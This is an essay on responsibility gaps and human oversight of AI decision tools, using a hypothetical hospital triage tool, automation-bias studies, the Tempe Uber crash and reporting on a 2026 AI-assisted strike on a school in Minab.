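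Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, defend the idea of a responsibility gap but accept part of this reply. They agree that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for deploying an unpredictable system that unlawfully kills civilians, and that a car company manager can be culpable for putting an unpredictable vehicle on the road. They consider it more controversial to call developers culpable, since developers have less power over such decisions.

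Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared AI systems to bridges, which sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable because the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the dispute is about whether standards for reasonable precautions can be set for AI in the same way. They also object to a threshold of risk "as low as technologically feasible", because engineers could end up judging their own work. They note that courts hearing medical negligence cases have been moving away from relying exclusively on the medical profession's opinion.

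This is a good reason to let people outside the company decide how well a triage tool must perform, but it supports a weaker claim than Matthias's. Matthias argued that the makers and operators of learning machines are unable *in principle* to predict what the machines will do. If blame is uncertain because nobody has agreed on a standard of care, regulators, courts and hospitals can work one out.

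### Directing the machine and demanding answers

In 2018, Sven Nyholm objected to the idea that these machines act alone. People set the goals of automated cars and weapons, supervise and update them, and can take them out of service. He describes this as a collaboration directed by people, and he looks for responsibility among them. This weakens the second premise, since someone can direct a collaboration without predicting every move in it, as a head nurse directs a ward without knowing what each nurse will do next. In the hospital, the company updates the tool, the board can switch it off, and the nurse can refuse a rating.

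Roos de Jong replied to Nyholm in 2020 that finding several responsible people does not tell us who is responsible for what. She also thought he had left out the retribution gap, John Danaher's term for when people want to punish someone but have no fitting target.

In his 2021 paper "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap", Daniel Tigard questions the inference that if no one can be blamed, no one is responsible. Holding someone responsible can also mean demanding an explanation or expecting her to do better next time, and people can still do both when blame is out of place. The relatives can ask the company how it tested the tool even if its tests were beyond reproach.

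If responsibility takes several forms, it can also fail in several ways. For example, the relatives may find that nobody can answer them.

### Four gaps in the triage case

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish gaps in four kinds of responsibility. Culpability is blameworthiness. Moral accountability is the everyday duty to explain oneself to other people, and public accountability, in Bovens's sense, is the accountability that public bodies owe to a forum. Active responsibility is close to forward-looking responsibility. The hospital examples below are added for illustration.

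| Gap | What is missing | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom it would be fair to blame | The tool fails in a way that the company, the board and the nurse had no reasonable chance to foresee |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part to others | The nurse cannot tell the relatives why the patient's rating was low |
| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decisions to a forum | An inspector asks a public hospital how the tool sets priorities, and the company calls this a trade secret |
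| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | An engineer thinks patient safety is the hospital's concern, or a nurse knows she should check but gives in to pressure to clear the queue |

Only some of this problem comes from machine learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that companies and bureaucracies could produce gaps in culpability long before AI, because so many people take part in what they do. Public accountability suffers when discretion moves from officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms. On the ward, nurses used to decide for each patient who was "low priority". Whoever chose the score below which a patient gets that label made the decision in advance, and the relatives will probably never meet that person.

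A more explainable tool would help the nurse answer the relatives, but it would not close all four gaps. Experts may be able to work out months later why a complex system failed, but that does not help a nurse who has to decide that evening. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore put much of their hope in active responsibility. If the engineer had thought it her job to ask which patients were missing from the training records, she might have prevented the death. It would also be much easier to say who was to blame if she had found out and said nothing.

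### Whether a gap would be bad

In 2022, Peter Königs asked when exactly responsibility gaps are supposed to occur and why anyone should worry about them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had already argued that gaps in culpability are worrying because people who can legitimately avoid blame have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to be compensated. Victims may also be tempted to look for a scapegoat, since their anger has no legitimate target.

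*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that two purposes of holding people responsible, preventing further harm and affirming the victim's dignity, can both sometimes be achieved when there is no one to punish. For example, a programmer may be able to repair a faulty algorithm, and a funeral can express respect for the dead.

Neither the repair nor the funeral fully replaces blame. The repair comes after the first death, while the prospect of blame can make people careful beforehand. A funeral honours the patient's life but does not acknowledge that anyone wronged them. But if everybody was careful, there was no carelessness to deter and no wrong to acknowledge. The relatives may still need money, and a compensation fund can pay them without blaming anyone. Most of the damage therefore comes from cases where somebody *was* careless and uses the machine's unpredictability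 as an excuse.

Sparrow thinks respect for the enemy in war requires that someone be answerable for killing them, whatever the effect on incentives. Königs rejects this argument too. If Sparrow is right, it would be wrong to use a weapon whose killings no one can answer for, even if it killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, whereas a hospital could reasonably accept a tool that saves lives and occasionally fails without anyone being at fault.

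Danaher argued in 2022 that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because whoever makes them fails someone. For example, a doctor with one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it must fail one of them. She can tell herself that the choice is not really tragic, accept the burden of making it, or leave it to a colleague. Danaher suggests that leaving it to a machine could reduce the burden, provided people accept that nobody is then fully responsible for the outcome.

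This may be a kindness to the doctor when the patients' claims are equal. It does not apply to the triage case, where the patient died because a rating was wrong, not because two good reasons conflicted. Even in the case of the single bed, people decided to hand over the choice and how many beds to pay for. A hospital that calls every shortage a tragedy could stop asking whether it caused the shortage.

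### Many hands

A responsibility gap, where nobody meets the conditions for blame, differs from the problem of many hands, where many people contributed and each can point to another. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 paper about public officials. Because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he argued, it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. He proposed asking what each official contributed, what she knew and whether she could have acted differently, rather than assigning all responsibility to the person at the top or to the organisation as a whole.

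Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in 1996, using the Therac-25 radiation accidents as a main example. She warned that people treat software bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, which lets everyone involved avoid answering for the harm. People could use Matthias's claim that errors are an unavoidable part of learning in the same way. A company that admits its triage tool will make some errors may still have to explain why it did not find a particular one.

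*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates the problem of many hands with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship had design faults. The chapter concludes that several people were responsible and that the difficulty is finding out who was responsible for what, and how much.

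More information does not always settle who is to blame. Suppose the company left elderly patients out of its training records, the board shortened its trial, the ward manager cut the time for each check, and the nurse skimmed the notes. An investigator could know all of this and still find that no single lapse was serious enough to justify blaming one person for the death. She could blame each of them for their own lapse, but the relatives might not find that a satisfactory answer.

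The excuses also tend to support one another. The company relied on the hospital's trial, the board relied on the company's tests and the nurse's check, and the nurse relied on a tool the board had approved. Relying on someone else's check is a good excuse only if there was reason to believe the other person was checking. An investigator can ask each of them what reason they had.

### The strike on the school in Minab

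On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. In March, Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) had reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.

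Some facts do not depend on anonymous sources. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. The school had its own website. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes. Its AI tools included Anthropic's language model Claude.

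The United States has not published an official account of the causes of the strike. The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation when O'Connor (2026) wrote *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published on 26 November. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission's finding is not a court verdict, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

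The detailed account of what went wrong comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who spoke to reporters without giving their names. They told the Los Angeles Times that the strike resulted from an accumulation of smaller decisions:

- The site was still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.
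- The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff had once spent hours preparing target lists, and Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes.
- The Defense Secretary had cut most of the units that work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the school site.
- Some personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say why.

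A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it does not show that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier.

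If the officials' account is right, Minab is a poor example of Matthias's gap, which arises when a system learns something nobody could foresee. The officials describe an outdated record that passed through a hurried process in which people assumed that someone or something else had checked it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. Former military officials went further in March, saying that humans, not AI, were to blame. That leaves the problem of many hands, because "humans" could mean the analyst, the staff who maintained the database, the planners or the people who cut the review teams.

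In a Bloomberg interview reported in June by Manson and Chang in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company's principle is that "a human makes the final decision" and that he thought it had been obeyed. He also said that he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played in the strike. His view that the principle was obeyed is therefore a belief about what happened inside Central Command, not evidence of it, although Central Command's chief has also said that humans kept the final authority.

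Even if both men are right, their accounts establish only that a human was in the loop, not who that person was or what she knew about the site. Most of the reported failures happened before anyone gave final approval, and the person who gave it may have seen only a target that others had already cleared. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of technology in disaster response, warns that organisations can turn principles such as meaningful human control into logs and formal authorisations that show control only on paper.

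The UN mission concluded that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, which is more serious than negligence. If that is correct, nobody can excuse the strike by saying that the danger was unforeseeable. But the finding, as The Straits Times reports it, is about the United States and does not establish which individuals were reckless. The person who approved the strike may never have seen the notes of the analyst who noticed the changes, and that analyst may have had no part in the approval.

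More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon in March whether a human had verified the target. By September, the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, according to the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Congress and the public therefore lack an official explanation because the Pentagon has decided to withhold its report, and making Maven easier to explain would not change that.

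## What an operator needs before oversight carries responsibility

Officials said after the Minab strike that humans had kept the final authority, but campaigners against autonomous weapons had already recognised that a human could be present and have little control. The organisation Article 36 called for *meaningful human control* over the use of force, and many governments adopted the phrase without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines it in a way that also works outside war.

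### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see strong reasons to run into the street and help an injured person, yet be unable to go, so her decision does not respond to her reasons. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin and cannot blame it for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on this theory by treating a machine as part of the process by which people decide, and they apply the two requirements to people and machine together.

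The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that matter to those reasons. We test for this by asking what the system would do if the reasons or the facts were different. One example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

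The triage tool could go wrong in the same way. Suppose nurses recorded many symptoms for patients who were obviously ill, and the tool learned from those records to rely on the length of the list. It correctly rates a man with chest pain, nausea, sweating and dizziness as urgent. If the same man had mentioned only the chest pain, it would have rated him as low priority. The hospital wants to treat him early because his heart may be failing, but the tool's ratings don't depend on that.

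The condition does not specify whose reasons count. They may belong to designers or legislators, so a system can be under meaningful human control even when it sometimes goes against its operator. The reasons can also be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon does what she wants, so she is in control and clearly culpable. A hospital that set its tool to favour privately insured patients would be in control in the same sense.

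Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. The condition is not met if one person has only the first kind of understanding and another has only the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will deal with them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. They conclude that nobody in this case satisfies the condition and that there is a responsibility gap.

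A hospital can have a human in the loop and fail both conditions. The tool relies on the number of symptoms to rate patients, and the nurse sees only a coloured label and confirms every rating. No rating takes effect without her, but she would confirm the same label if the patient were much sicker, so the tool and nurse together do not track the danger to the patient. The company's engineers know the tool does badly with short lists of symptoms but think nobody could hold them responsible for what happens on a ward. The board and the nurse know they will be held responsible, but the company has never told them about the weakness.

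The hospital could fix either failure without fixing the other. If the nurse gets the notes and enough time, a mention of chest pain can change her decision, and tracking improves even if nobody understands the tool. If the company instead explains the weakness to a medical director who accepts responsibility for using the tool, the tracing condition is met, but the nurse still sees only a label. The director can then insist on showing her the notes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven value tracing mainly because it puts someone in place who is able and motivated to prevent harm.

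"In a position to understand" is a vague phrase, and a board's responsibility can depend on how it is read. Suppose the weakness appears on page 90 of a manual that the board never opened. If the board was in a position to understand it, almost any organisation with a manual meets the condition. If it was not, a board can escape responsibility by leaving manuals unread. It is more sensible to say that people are in a position to understand whatever someone in their role could reasonably be expected to find out, though they can still dispute what is reasonable. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) reports that critics call the concept of meaningful human control ill-defined and say it gives designers no concrete guidance. The paper proposes four more practical properties, one of which is that a person's responsibility should be commensurate with her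 ability and authority to control the system.

That property matters to the nurse because the tracing condition can be met even if she lacks the necessary understanding. It requires only that someone has that understanding, and that person may be a director who is at home when the patient arrives.

### Four conditions for the operator herself

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask when a particular person's oversight is effective. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that an overseer can do this if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three together make her morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility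 plus fitting intentions.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A nurse lacks it if she presses "reject" but the software restores the same rating and the doctors go on calling patients in the original order. She is then not to blame for the patient's place in the queue, unless she could have told a doctor in person. Sterz and colleagues call such buttons pseudo-options and distinguish them from real options that are merely unattractive. If each rejection requires 20 minutes of paperwork, the nurse still has causal power, but whoever designed the paperwork shares the blame when she doesn't use it.

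People who lack a real choice also feel less involved. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those with one. This is evidence about how overseers see themselves, but a hospital should still worry about it, because a nurse who feels that nothing depends on her has little motive to look closely.

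*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including the risk, the state of the system and what an intervention would achieve. The nurse with the coloured label lacks it and, unless her ignorance is her own fault, is not to blame for confirming the rating. Read literally, the definition would also excuse a nurse who could open the notes with one click but never does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording is better because it would not excuse this second nurse, who was in a position to know.

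Someone has *self-control* if she can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues say that severe lack of sleep, drugs and seizures can take this away, as can work so uneventful that a normal person cannot keep her mind from wandering. A nurse at the end of a double shift, for example, might look at the words "chest pain" without taking them in. She is to blame if she is exhausted because she chose to stay out all night before work, but if the hospital was short of staff and ordered her to stay on, the blame lies with whoever drew up the rota.

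Finally, an overseer with *fitting intentions* wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight. A nurse may have the notes, time and power to reject a rating but confirm it because she dislikes drunk patients. She meets the three conditions for moral responsibility and misuses her position, so blame is easiest to justify in her case. Blame is harder to justify if the hospital has given her conflicting duties. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must both prevent unfair rejections and invite only the best candidates. Similarly, if a nurse's manager judges her by how fast the queue moves, the hospital has encouraged her intention to prioritize speed.

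A nurse who meets all four conditions is not to blame for every error she misses. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and careful people make mistakes. To blame her, one has to show that she fell short of what a careful nurse would have done, and that depends on how many errors careful reviewers catch.

### How often reviewers catch errors

Researchers studied this long before language models, first in aviation. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they found that people grow complacent about automated systems and adopt advice without verifying it (*automation bias*), and they explained both by how people divide their attention. Sterz and colleagues add that it is rational to attend to something else while a system works reliably.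 If nothing bad happens for some time, people develop what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". A more accurate triage tool could therefore make the nurse less likely to notice the errors that remain.

Expertise reduces the influence of wrong advice but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers invented the suggestions and decided how many would be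 wrong, so the experiment shows how strongly bad advice can influence experts, but not how often it does so in a clinic.

Legislators have nevertheless relied heavily on human reviewers. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about two controversial American risk-assessment tools, one for criminal courts and one for child welfare. Canada, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that involve facial recognition.

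Green found that most research shows people cannot reliably do the checking that human oversight rules assign to them. He argues that these rules do harm by making faulty tools look acceptable and letting vendors and agencies shift accountability to the operator, who becomes what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so his criticism does not apply to audits or to public control over which tools an agency buys.

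He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval. For the hospital, this might mean running a trial before the board signs a contract, inserting wrong ratings and counting how many the nurses catch. Four years later, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) still describes a human in the loop as the safeguard that American policymakers are adopting by default.

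Newer experiments test people who know about the danger. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design of a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

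Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those with flawed advice. They also ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, so if the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases with planted errors, the drop there was about twice as large. No group worked without AI, so we cannot tell whether flawed advice was worse than none. There was also no untrained group, which might have done even worse.

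*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 trained physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The ratings came from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Since the physicians got both cues at once, the trial does not show which of them mattered. If the traffic light mattered, the physicians were relying on other models to identify doubtful advice, which works only as long as those models do not make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

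In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer and the sources it cited, and could then change their own answer. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

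In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. These cases test oversight, and the physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of them. When they thought that none of the cited sources supported the system's answer, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they did so in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged which sources were supportive, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, the difference suggests that showing the nurse a source beside each rating could make a wrong rating more persuasive. Explanations may not protect her from wrong ratings either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

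People also seem to check finished text poorly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted, and about the same share of the omissions.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports much more reassuring results from a trial. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations, and harm from adopting a wrong AI answer accounted for 0.2%. But these are shares of all observations, which are bound to be small if the AI is seldom wrong. The dermatology physicians gave up 17 right answers for wrong advice, which was 35% of the cases where that could happen but only 2% of all their decisions. A hospital needs the share of all patients to measure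 how much harm a tool does, but to find out whether the nurse is a safeguard, it has to know what share of the tool's errors she catches.

AI advice may also improve people's decisions more than human review improves AI's. In a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, also described in *AI Consilium*, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. But physicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. This doesn't prove the physicians added nothing, and diagnostic scores don't measure other contributions, such as noticing that a patient is frightened.

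None of these experiments tested nurses doing triage. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most controlled studies of oversight for using artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A nurse with the patient in front of her may see that he has gone grey, which she could not see in a written case. She also has less time than the physicians in Pakistan, who had over 12 minutes per case. Triage nurses have three to five minutes to combine complaints, vital signs and medical history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*.

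If trained physicians with more time often miss planted errors, the nurse's failure to catch one is weak evidence that she was careless. An investigator would need more specific evidence, such as a log showing that she never opened the notes.

### Letting the operator take over

Methnani and colleagues propose *variable autonomy* as a remedy, in which a system's independence can change while it is in use. Designers must decide which aspects of that independence can change, who may change them, and when. These aspects might include what the system may do without permission, how many tasks it handles, or what information it can see. In some designs only the human can shift control, and in others the system can too.

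In the hospital, a nurse might take over rating patients with chest pain and leave sprained ankles to the tool. On a crowded night, she could hand some of her patients back to it. The tool might also pass her a patient whose symptoms look unlike anything in its training records. This would concentrate her attention where it is most useful. If these roles were settled before launch, an investigator could later establish who had control when a patient arrived.

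Methnani and colleagues present variable autonomy as a way to ensure meaningful human control. It gives the operator causal power, but she also has to know when to take over, and automation bias makes that moment easy to miss. She can't rely on the tool to alert her either, because high confidence in a wrong answer would not trigger a handover of the patient.

The paper acknowledges that the person may not respond to a request, that a sudden handover in a dangerous situation can itself cause a failure, and that too much information can overwhelm her. Whoever receives control must be capable, available and authorised to use it. A nurse who is resuscitating someone in the next room is not available, even if the screen offers her control. If the hospital later says that she could have taken over, it should have to show that she was warned and was free to respond.

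### Time, training and the authority to refuse

Changing the job itself may help more. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* notes that earlier reviews linked overreliance to complex tasks, mental load and the demands of verification. A hospital can reduce all of these by giving the nurse fewer ratings to check. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, it takes effect automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, people have done better when they could choose only from the set.

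In triage, the tool might rate one patient "low" and another "low or urgent", and the nurse would decide only the second case. She would have time to read that patient's notes, but she would never see a patient whom the tool confidently and wrongly rated "low". The hospital would have removed human review for those patients, and the board that approved the cut-off, rather than the nurse, would be accountable for what happened to them.

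The hospital could also hide the rating until the nurse has made her own judgement. Sterz and colleagues recommend considering this because seeing a number early draws attention to evidence that fits it. The protection is only partial, since the dermatology physicians wrote down their own answers first and still abandoned some correct ones. Triage would also take as long as it does without the tool, so a board that bought the tool to save time would lose most of that benefit.

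Training that exposes people to a system's mistakes can make them better at spotting such mistakes later, according to Sterz and colleagues. The trial in Pakistan shows that a general course does not guarantee this. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue for a different kind of training. Because nobody can fully explain many of these systems, they want institutions to develop people's practical judgement, the ability to see what matters in a situation that no rule covers. An experienced nurse who senses that something is wrong with a quiet patient is using this judgement. Their argument is philosophical, though, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study still got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

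Motivation also depends on the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and work-design research, links the four conditions to a role that people find meaningful, tasks that hold their attention, and room to master the work and make their own decisions. A job that consists of confirming coloured labels for eight hours provides little of any of these.

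However skilled she is, the nurse needs to be able to refuse a rating without suffering for it. Sterz and colleagues warn that an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand because she fears she could not justify changing it. The hospital could ask for a one-line reason whether she confirms or rejects a rating, so that agreeing with the machine would no longer spare her an explanation. If the hospital won't give her the authority to refuse, the principle of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues implies that it must hold her responsible for less.

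### When the operator knows that her check is empty

Suppose the nurse who sees the coloured label realises, after a month of using the tool, that her confirmations mean nothing. She cannot tell which ratings are wrong, but she knows that nobody is checking them.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that operators have a "meta-task responsibility" to find out whether a system will allow them to do what they ought to do. Their example is a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic system for avoiding collisions. He should check beforehand, or have someone else check, that he will be able to meet his obligations in the cockpit. If he could have done so but did not, and the system then prevents him from avoiding a crash, he can be to blame because he missed the check. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed him, responsibility passes to that person.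 Designers must make sure that operators can carry out such checks without undue difficulty.

This supports a duty on the nurse to tell the hospital what she knows. She is better placed than the board to notice the problem, and reporting it is usually a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. Once she has reported it, the board can no longer claim it did not know. *NAIL-G*, a proposed framework for nurses' competence with AI, includes checking a tool before use and escalating concerns about hazards. If she says nothing, doctors will keep assuming that someone has looked at the patients marked low, and she will share the blame for that assumption.

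The duty is weaker where speaking up is dangerous or useless. Longo observes that operators may remain formally responsible while losing the practical conditions they need to dissent. A nurse whose manager punishes complaints may reasonably go to her union or professional body instead. If she has good reason to fear for her job, her silence is easier to excuse.

It is harder to say whether she must refuse the role. If her check catches one error in four, some patients will be worse off when she leaves, unless her refusal makes the hospital fix the process. If it catches none, her confirmations only persuade other people that a check has taken place. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a case in which a captain tells a man named Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will die. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that the captain, who set up the choice, is responsible for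 the threat. The board has likewise set up the nurse's choice between taking part in an empty procedure and leaving her patients, and it bears most of the responsibility for whichever she chooses.

Often she can take the less drastic step of continuing to care for patients but refusing to record a rating as checked when she had no means of checking it. She can write "confirmed without access to notes", which keeps the queue moving without misleading anyone. If the hospital insists on a plain "confirmed", it is asking her to help mislead doctors and patients. She then has a strong reason to refuse the task, though not necessarily to give up her job.

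Many operators will never be able to make this choice because they cannot tell that their oversight is ineffective. A triage nurse rarely learns what happened to the patients she confirmed as low priority unless the hospital tells her.

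## Why blame falls on the person nearest the machine

When a patient dies after a nurse confirms an AI system's recommendation, the hospital's log shows her name beside the word "confirmed". Her click came last, and it is easier to picture than an engineer's choice of training records years earlier. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) describes how the nearest operator often takes the moral and legal blame when a whole system fails, although she had limited control over it. Elish named this a *moral crumple zone* after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

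Elish's older examples come from nuclear power and aviation. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in the steam generator. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged it. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began but had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

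American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even if the autopilot flies most of the way. Under its certification, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot has officially failed. A hospital could end up with the same arrangement if its contract for a triage tool defines a certain number of errors as acceptable and assigns the nurse to catch them.

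Not every accident creates a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiation overdoses became public, nearly two years after the first one, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly in the first days after a highly publicised accident, especially if the machine did what its designers intended and the operator could see that something was wrong. Porter and colleagues mention another reason for blaming the nearest operator, who is often the easiest person to sue.

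Being blamed in this way can harm operators long after the accident. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper about military teams that work with AI, treats such blame as a cause of moral injury, the lasting distress of being part of something that violates one's moral beliefs. Its example is the attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military punished some of the personnel involved, but nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the systems that had led to the attack.

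### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had developed the driving system, installed it in a Volvo and put the car on the road, so it was both designer and deployer. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was on the loop. She sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

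The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before impact. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

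The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and held off braking for one second. The engineers had built in this delay because they feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

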